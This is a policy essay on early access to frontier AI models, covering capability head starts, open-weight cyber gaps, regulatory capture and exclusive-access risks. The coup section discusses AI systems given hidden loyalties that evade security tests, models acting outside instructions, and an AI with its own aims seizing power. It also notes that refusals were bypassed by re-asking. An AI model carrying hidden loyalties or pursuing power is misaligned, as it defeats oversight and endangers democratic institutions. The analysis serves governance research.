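Copying is easier in Microsoft's case. A partner can forward a description of a flaw in seconds, and Microsoft can't see it happen, which is probably why it has publicly named only one leaker in its inquiries since 2008. A partner that doesn't hold an AI model's weights can forward only the model's answers.

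But a leaked notice does limited damage, because it concerns one flaw and its value drops sharply once customers install the update. A model keeps finding new flaws, including ones in software whose makers know nothing about the scheme, so someone who wrongly gains access may benefit for months. Microsoft also excludes companies that make tools for attacking networks, whereas Anthropic's Red Team Access exists partly for them.

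AI is also changing what people can do with a few hours' notice. Microsoft (2026) reported in its annual survey of digital threats that AI had compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes". In 2012, a partner with six hours' notice might have struggled to write a good detection rule, but an AI model may now help it do so comfortably. Anyone who received a leaked notice could use the same help to build an attack before the update came out.

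## How long a head start lasts

Microsoft's security partners lose their advantage each month when the update comes out, because everyone then has the same information. Organisations with early access to a frontier model lose exclusive use of it when it is released generally. Whether they stay ahead after that depends on what they did with the model during early access.

Many gains from early access end when the model is released. The 25 business customers of Heron, an invented model, had it two weeks before the public. If one of them used it to write reports faster, its competitors could do the same from 26 May, and the customer kept only the time it had saved. Other gains continue after release. A bank that used Heron to repair its payment system still has the repaired system a year later, and its staff still know how to work with the model. An intelligence agency that used a few weeks'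 head start to get into a foreign network may still be inside it. A gain compounds when it helps to produce the next one. Heron's developer can use the model to build a successor sooner, and then use the successor in the same way.

Lasting gains shift power most when they shut other people out. The bank's rivals have lost only time, because they can still repair their own systems. A software company that launches first may sign customers to three-year contracts, and its rivals can't win those customers until the contracts run out. Patents last longer. In the United States, a patent goes to the first inventor to file and runs for 20 years from filing. If two companies would have reached the same invention with the same model, the one that got access two weeks earlier could file first and own the patent.

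### Turning days into a multiple

The value of a head start also depends on how fast models are improving. If ability doubles every d months, a model w months newer than a rival's has 2^(w/d) times the ability. This ratio is 2 when w equals d, and barely above 1 when w is much shorter than d.

The formula requires a measure of ability, usually the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model should complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

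If horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 108 days, a 30-day window is 0.28 of a doubling. The newest model's horizon would then be 1.21 times as long as that of a rival's model 30 days older, or 27 hours against about 22. The 90-day window in the leaked draft of Executive Order 14409 would have raised that ratio to 1.78 and left the rival with about 15 hours.

The answer depends on d, and two other estimates give slower doubling times. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at 7 months for 2019 to 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

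| Head start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (government access under the order) | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 42 days (Heron's trusted partners over the public) | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| 84 days (Heron's own staff over the public) | 1.32 | 1.51 | 1.71 |
| 90 days (the leaked draft) | 1.35 | 1.56 | 1.78 |
| 4 months (low end of the open-weight gap) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
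| 7 months (high end of the open-weight gap) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Because the order fixes its early-access window in days, the government's lead over the trusted partners is worth more when models improve faster, even if nobody amends the order.

The formula's 1.21 is an average, because models arrive in jumps. Suppose a new model comes out every 108 days with double the time horizon of the last, and partners get each one 30 days early. The time horizon available to partners is then twice everyone else's for 30 days and the same for the other 78. The geometric mean of that ratio over the 108 days is 1.21.

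### What the multiple leaves out

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With a 10% change either way, a 30-day lead would multiply the time horizon by between 1.19 and 1.24, a difference too small to matter here. The horizons are much less certain. If the human task times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as the people METR timed differed from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the comparison of 27 hours with 22 is only an illustration.

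Equal multiples of task length may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, the relationship between length and difficulty was close to regular, so the problem is smaller for today's models, which handle tasks lasting hours.

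The larger problem is that task length on a benchmark is a poor guide to what an organisation can get done. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates in the style of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's real work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's measurement and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If d is longer for real work, a month's head start is worth less than 1.21.

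A larger budget can also make up for later access. In a Lyptus Research study of 291 cyber tasks, reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so by its figures, five times the budget had the same effect as about ten months of progress. An outsider with an older model and more to spend could therefore match a partner with a newer one, at least on tasks like these. But partners can raise their budgets too, and the Glasswing partners had credits from Anthropic to do so.

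These corrections help little when the newer model crosses a threshold that the previous one doesn't reach. If one model can finish a break-in and the previous model stalls at the last step, a small difference in task length may have very large consequences. Claude Mythos Preview mattered to defenders because it could produce working attacks that earlier models couldn't.

### The distance to open-weight models

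General release ends early users' advantage over paying customers, but attackers may also want a model that nobody monitors. For them, the important date is the release of an equally strong open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put those models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber, and described the gap as preparation time for defenders.

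The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks. It also said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did nothing special to get the best out of them.

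Open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Combining AISI's 4-to-7-month lag for open models with METR's 3.6-month doubling time gives closed models a lead of 2.2 to 3.8 times. But METR's doubling time covers mostly software tasks, while AISI's covers cyber tasks and, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes, is for 80% reliability. Using AISI's own doubling time of 4.7 months gives a lead of 1.8 to 2.8 times. That may be a little low, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat AISI's trend. Lyptus put both the open-model lag and the doubling time at 5.7 months, which makes the lead exactly 2 times. So closed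 models are probably two to three times ahead on cyber tasks, though it is uncertain what such a multiple means.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, briefly made the gap look much smaller. Moonshot unveiled it on 17 July and said its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable (*Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (2026), it went straight to first place in a ranking for building the visible parts of websites, ahead of Claude Fable 5, though it still trailed GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen (2026) wrote in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

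Less than a week after the launch, AISI and CAISI published their joint cyber test of K3. The tests included ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A model can therefore match the best at one kind of work and be far behind at another, so a claim about "the gap" means little unless it specifies the ability.

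Moonshot's next model did close most of the distance. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

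Project Glasswing's head start lasted about seven months. Its first partners got Mythos Preview by 7 April, and by November anyone could download a model as strong as Mythos Preview's successor. In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to reach this level, but not before December. The downloadable model came from only one company, but one such model is enough for an attacker.

Downloading a model is easier than running it, however. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Even Moonshot ran short of computers. Three days after unveiling K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). A government or a well-funded criminal group can rent enough machines, but a lone attacker gains much less from publication than the word "open" suggests.

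### Two seconds early

Finance offers an unusually well-measured case of early access. In 2007 Thomson Reuters acquired exclusive rights to distribute the University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment, a telephone survey of American households that often moves share prices. It released each reading to ordinary subscribers at 9:55:00 a.m. About a dozen trading firms, each paying more than $6,000 a month, got it two seconds earlier in a format their computers could read directly. Thomson Reuters suspended the early release in July 2013 under pressure from New York's attorney general, but continued to distribute the index.

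*Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) examines 54 of these releases using trading records for futures on the S&P 500 share index. In the first of the two seconds, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, compared with 87 a second on days without news. Bad readings pushed the price down by about 0.10%, and good ones pushed it up by about 0.07%. More than 85% of that movement took place within 200 milliseconds. By 9:55:00, when other investors got the news, the price already reflected it.

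Hu and colleagues also tested whether the early release caused prices to settle so quickly. After a similar survey of business managers, which everyone received at once, the price kept drifting for several more seconds. The same drift appeared after the Michigan index once Thomson Reuters ended the early release. They concluded that the early release had made prices adjust faster and with less volatility, and that those who received the index early had an advantage only during the two seconds, when fast traders were mostly trading with each other.

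*Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined trading in individual NASDAQ shares during the same two seconds and found that traders who moved first still earned "substantive profits". Both results can be true, because the information was worth nothing after two seconds but those traders kept their profits, which came from whoever was on the other side of the trade.

People with early access seem to gain more from it when the head start is longer. For a time, the American markets regulator, the SEC, sent companies' filings to a small group of investors before the public, with a delay that varied at random. *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, by Jackson, Jiang and Mitts, found that those investors took minutes, not seconds, to trade on what they learned, and that prices reflected more of their information when the delay was longer. Working out what to do with a new AI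 model takes longer than understanding a filing, so a two-week window may be too short for many organisations to use well.

These studies are better evidence about some kinds of early access than others. An early look at a survey result offers no further gain once the price has moved, and much the same is true of an individual software flaw once the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. The holder of a model, however, can apply it to a new task every day until the early access period ends.

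Another difference is that Hu and colleagues assumed ordinary investors knew about the arrangement and could protect themselves by not trading during those two seconds. A company bidding for a contract in 2026 can't avoid competing with a rival that has a better model, because the US government withholds the names of its trusted partners.

Anthropic's figures for Glasswing count flaws that partners found and repaired. They show that firms such as Mozilla made lasting gains, but not whether the firms left outside fell behind. The fall in security companies' shares in March does not show this either, because it came before investors knew who the partners would be. A test modelled on the Michigan study would be fairer. Some partners joined by 7 April and others on 2 June, so researchers could compare how often, over the following year, attackers broke into the products of each group and of similar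 firms that never joined.

### Whether a lead can grow

A fixed early-access window gives a constant lead. Someone who always gets models 30 days early will have one 1.21 times as capable as everyone else's both this year and next, if the doubling time d stays the same. The lead grows only if the leader also improves faster. If two developers start level, and one's models double in ability every 3.6 months while the other's double every 7.2, the first developer's models will be 3.2 times as capable after one year and 10 times as capable after two.

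The main reason to expect this is in-house use, because developers use their newest models to build the next ones. In November, METR published an assessment of how much this was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised its main findings. Capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. ("RSI" in his title is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

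If that continued, even a short delay would matter a great deal. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The lead formula gives a rough idea of the effect. With d at 3.6 months, a rival four months behind faces a 2.2-fold lead. If d fell to one month, the same delay would give a 16-fold lead.

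But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its competitors. OpenAI also uses its models for research and is speeding up. When all the leading developers accelerate together, the gap between them in months can stay the same or shrink, although each month then represents more progress. The gap between these developers and everyone else would widen.

Rivals also learn from each release, which can shrink a lead that would otherwise grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Heron's developer is 84 days ahead of a rival, and that having the better model makes its research 20% faster during those 84 days. It gains about 17 more days, so it starts the next generation 101 days ahead, and the two after that 121 and 145 days ahead. If the rival also closes a quarter of the gap in each generation by copying published ideas, hiring the leader's staff and training on its models' answers,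 the lead instead falls from 84 days to 76, then 68, then 61. With the same 20% speedup, the lead holds steady if the rival closes a sixth of the gap each time. Whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on whether the leader's own models pull it ahead faster than rivals catch up.

Public evidence so far suggests that rivals are keeping up. The open-weight gap that AISI measured on cyber tasks narrowed between 2025 and July 2026 and had not obviously widened by December. AISI also cites outside data showing that the gap in general ability had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. If compounding were already strong enough to lock in a lead, both gaps should have been growing.

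AISI measures the gap between public releases, though, so it misses periods of in-house use, such as Anthropic's six weeks with Mythos Preview. A developer that kept its best models in-house for longer could pull ahead without changing the measured gap. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so the measured gap could be too large or too small, but the developers with the most computing power have the most to gain from keeping a strong model to themselves.

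The better argument that outside partners gain a lasting advantage is that they get early access repeatedly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days apart. At that pace, a partner that got every model 30 days early would be ahead 43% of the time. Each lead would matter little by itself, but the partner's salespeople could truthfully tell customers every few months that they already had the next model. The partner's early-access status could then last much longer than any single lead, especially if the developer renews it automatically.

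However, a partner's rivals get the same model a few weeks later, can spend more on computing in the meantime, and may need months to reorganise their work around any new model anyway. These points seem decisive for most partners, except for contracts, patents and break-ins, where being first settles the matter. It is less clear how long a developer's lead lasts, because outsiders see least of the gains that would compound. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes it has a lead worth protecting.

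## Capture, favouritism and the concentration of power

A head start of a few weeks may matter little, but whoever grants it can do so again with every new model, so companies have a reason to seek their favour. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. An industry often prefers control of entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. By 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

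Early access is somewhat like a subsidy that newcomers can't share. A partner's place is worth most while its competitors are outside, so partners have little reason to help others get in. But Stigler also found that politics could favour small firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest American refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, compared with 3.8% for the largest. A small refiner could complain to a member of Congress about its quota, but a small software company can hardly do that about a list of partners it has never seen.

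Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now treat the article as the source of the idea.

### What would count as proof

Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. But almost any policy benefits somebody, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a higher standard, under which capture occurs when an industry intentionally acts to turn regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that others could disprove, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry tried to cause this and plausibly succeeded.

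They also separate weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, from strong capture, which makes the regulation worth abolishing or replacing. The law professor Engstrom (2013) adds that any such claim depends on working out what policy would otherwise have been, which is difficult.

Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration. Interest groups that took part in the same process disagreed about whether it was captured, even when she gave them the same definition. Groups that failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say it was captured.

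In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested measuring the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed. No statute sets out who should get a frontier model early, so the nearest substitute is the stated purpose of Executive Order 14409, which is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Suppose 200 companies had applied to be trusted partners and officials had approved 100. Among 40 applicants that had given money to the president's causes, they approved 32, or 80%. Among the other 160, they approved 68, or about 43%. That gap alone wouldn't prove favouritism, because large utilities and banks might give more money and also run more critical systems. A fair test would compare companies of similar size in the same industry. Outsiders can't begin this comparison because the partner list is secret.

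### Testers who need goodwill

AISI and CAISI test closed models under voluntary agreements, so a company that dislikes a report can withhold its next model. Congress has not written CAISI's duties, including those agreements, into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Frontier AI meets three conditions that, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), make capture more likely: the technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

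AISI's record is the best reply to the charge that it stays quiet to keep its access. It published its findings against GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI released the model, and it published a study of Mythos 5's misbehaviour weeks after Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1. An institute protecting its access would probably have waited. A stricter test would compare AISI's reports on closed models with its reports on open-weight models, which it can get without permission. If it described similar failures more gently when it needed the developer's cooperation, that would be evidence of dependence.

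CAISI has gone quieter, but the pressure seems to have come from the government. In June Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relying on Wall Street Journal reporting, said CAISI's ability to share its findings with the public was in question. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier. CAISI still published its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI in July.

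By November the US centre for AI safety had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Another version of the story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), adds that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If companies had captured the centre, one would expect it to be silent about their failures. But the companies aren't known to have asked for that silence, and one of the largest had asked for the opposite.

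### Between the companies and the institutes

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for a company that builds one. Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more. Companies could lend regulators staff, but officials might then go easy on a past or future employer.

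People have moved in both directions between AI companies and government AI safety institutes. The Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, as the American institute's head of AI safety (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In Britain, AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute when it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, later joined Anthropic.

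American ethics law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a particular contract or agreement they personally worked on, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. Neither rule stops them from working for the company. New officials should generally stay out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. A CAISI director who came straight from Anthropic might therefore have to leave dealings with Anthropic, one of the five main companies, to a deputy for a year, which would be inconvenient but manageable.

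The Trump administration dealt with the problem more bluntly. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, then picked Chris Fall before Burns had finished the hiring process. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes Burns's removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was in an open dispute with the administration. Fall had run a science office at the Energy Department in the first Trump administration, so he had no such ties. He resigned in July after about three months, and Mitchell reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in.

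Critics have also questioned appointments under President Biden. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a White House adviser from March 2021 to June 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. This evidence warrants further investigation but doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Anthropic was a new company with no product on sale at the time, and people can favour the same policy as a company without acting for it.

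The evidence on where officials go after leaving government is mildly reassuring. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. But these officers oversaw how agencies used AI, and most didn't test the products of a handful of companies that might later hire them. A study of former AISI and CAISI testers would be more useful, especially if it compared their reports on the companies they later joined with their reports on other companies.

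### Rules the largest firms see first

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the federal review framework, which smaller companies still can't read. Large firms can also reach senior officials directly. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's model to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who didn't directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A ten-person security company with the same concerns would probably have had to send an email without knowing whether anyone would respond.

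*How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of such influence. Kevin Wei, the lead author, was a fellow at RAND, a think tank which Matheny had led since 2022, and his co-authors were at Harvard. In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy. Two were current or former congressional staff. The others came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four of them worked in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

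Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two authors then coded the transcripts independently.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that officials discuss some problems and neglect others | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
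| Officials' deference to people of high status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most of those who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none, and fewer expected the licensing barriers that Stigler's theory predicts. The interviewees also proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation, so it would be hard to agree on a public interest to measure capture against.

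The counts measure how often experts thought of a channel, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small, and interviewees chose partly from a list Wei had given them. The interviews took place more than two years before the American framework existed. The counts are therefore more useful for deciding where to look. Information management, for instance, is a particular risk when officials know a model only through a version its developer chose, for as long as the developer allowed.

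Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much less cautious in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms and treat cooperation between governments and large AI companies as an emergency. But a list of mechanisms doesn't show that policy would have been different without them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the opposing view, arguing that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulation that keeps out competitors. It also argues that a central regulator would face more pressure from groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, schools and healthcare providers. OpenAI's public objection to customer-by-customer approval in June 2026 supports the claim about technology companies. But a company can benefit from a system it dislikes, and once a list exists, a firm on it has less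 reason to fight it than a firm left off it.

### When officials do the favouring

Officials can also use approval to reward companies they like and punish those they don't. This reverses ordinary capture, because the state makes firms serve its own interests or those of the people in office. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture doesn't cover this, because it requires action by a private interest. Stigler allowed for it when he called the state "a potential resource or threat to every industry".

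A court in California ruled that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but an appeals court later sided with the Defense Department under a different law.

The June export order is harder to judge. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking who said Anthropic had not done enough to "appreciate the ideological differences". That suggests a company could avoid trouble by being more agreeable, which should have no bearing on whether its model is dangerous. But the same report also gives a security reason from the White House, which said officials had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. If that is accurate, some restriction was reasonable whatever officials thought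 of the company's politics.

If officials play favourites, they should also be more lenient with firms they get on with. They did treat OpenAI, which had signed a deal with the Defense Department, more mildly than Anthropic. But they restricted OpenAI's next model too, which counts against the idea that they were simply rewarding friends and punishing enemies.

Fewer people now make the decisions. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, already chaired the administration's AI task force. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that he would also run the Office of the National Cyber Director, which held the messages clearing trusted partners, until the Senate confirmed a permanent head. The arrangement is temporary, and having one person in charge may speed up decisions. But it also means that the heads of the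 two bodies cannot check each other's decisions about partners.

### Could exclusive access lead to a coup?

A government that favours some companies still has to win elections and obey courts. In *AI-enabled coups*, a paper published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove these limits by letting a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

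The argument starts from the fact that a coup needs many people, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could make such people unnecessary. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal only to him, or a developer could give AI systems hidden loyalties that security tests miss and that the systems act on later.

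Davidson and his co-authors also describe how exclusive access could lead to a seizure of power. Senior people in a company or government might be the only users of a model better than the best human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. They could use it to accumulate power until they were able to take control. This would work only if several conditions held at once.

| What has to be true | Evidence for it in 2026 | Evidence against it |
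|---|---|---|
| The model can do what a coup now needs many people to do | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's practice network in all 12 attempts | Nobody was defending that network, and hacking alone can't hold a capital city |
| The group is far ahead of everyone else | Developers use their models for weeks before outsiders, and faster research makes each week worth more | An 84-day lead gives a time horizon about 1.7 times as long, and rivals have kept up |
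| The model does what the group wants | Some government users have versions that refuse less and that the developer can't monitor | Models still act outside their instructions, so plotters couldn't rely on them |
| Nobody finds out and stops it in time | Outsiders see little of in-house use | Many staff share the model, and any of them could report a plot |

The argument is weakest today in requiring a large lead. Several companies have models of similar strength, so if a rogue group at one company threatened a government, the government could turn to the others for help. This could change if research speeds up, because a lead of the same number of months would give a bigger advantage while the model was also becoming more useful to plotters. The four conditions aren't independent, so multiplying their small probabilities would understate the risk.

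The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are the closest thing to a real test of the arrangement. The few people who knew of them told the government. That reflects well on those people, but it is weak evidence that the arrangement works, because it relied on their choosing to speak.

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control it. The attempt would therefore make it easier for an AI with its own aims to take power. This might deter a sensible plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway and expose everyone else to the risk of both a human coup and an AI takeover.

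Lesser abuses, such as a government using a model to read its opponents' messages at scale, would require no loyal robots and only a modest lead over the public in AI capability.

### What the remedies cost

Published criteria for choosing partners are the easiest remedy. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST write them, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, and base them on what an organisation does. A firm that runs a water system could then see whether it qualifies. The main drawback is that some applicants would tailor their paperwork to the criteria. Officials could also apply the criteria unevenly, so publishing them works best alongside a public count of how many organisations applied and how many succeeded.

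Time limits on early access would stop a temporary advantage from becoming permanent. They would work better if they applied to an organisation's status as a partner than to each model, because a fixed date for wider release might let a dangerous model out before anyone had repaired the software it could attack. Partners could keep their status for a year and then reapply against newcomers, with an exception for those that run critical systems. Repeated vetting would take time, and defenders would lose some of the experience they had built up.

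A company that waited 60 days for a ruling on a 28-day head start would gain nothing by winning, so appeals should cover places in the programme and access to future models. Officials would have to give reasons for their decisions. Where those reasons might reveal intelligence about an applicant, a judge or inspector with a security clearance could hear the case in private. The government would lose some speed and discretion, but limiting its discretion is a main reason to allow appeals.

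Independent auditors are more expensive, and it is hard to make them independent of both developers and the government. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It suggests that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models instead, with government agencies making the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and skilled staff. But a ten-day assessment would take a third of the government's 30-day window. The centres also work under contract to the Defense Department, which protects them from Anthropic's influence but leaves them open to the department's, a problem if officials might punish a company.

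Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an independent standards body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. FINRA is funded by its members, and a similar AI body would be harder for politicians to use as a weapon but easier for the largest developers to influence. Funding it from both government and industry would take longer to set up but would probably make it harder for either side to control.

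Outside researchers could check claims that neither companies nor officials want checked. To find out what a model can do, they would need versions with some safeguards off, and each extra copy or account is another chance for theft. They would also need a lot of computing power. If developers chose the researchers and paid for the computing, they could gain the kind of influence over academics that ten of Wei's interviews identified. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for the field, which would move the cost to taxpayers or charities.

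The most direct remedy for exclusive access is to give several government bodies access at once, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing models among multiple parties. This would make it harder for one agency to hide what a model can do or to use it unobserved. Practice so far is mixed. The NSA had Mythos before CISA did, and Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was also missing from the task force, which experts thought would hamper its work with critical infrastructure operators.

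Giving more bodies access to a model creates more places from which it can leak, and agencies would have to pay for their own secure systems and staff. Wider access is worthwhile only if the bodies can disagree with each other. Three agencies that answer to the same official provide little more protection than one. A congressional office with cleared technical staff, or an allied institute such as AISI, would add more protection because the president can't dismiss the head of either.
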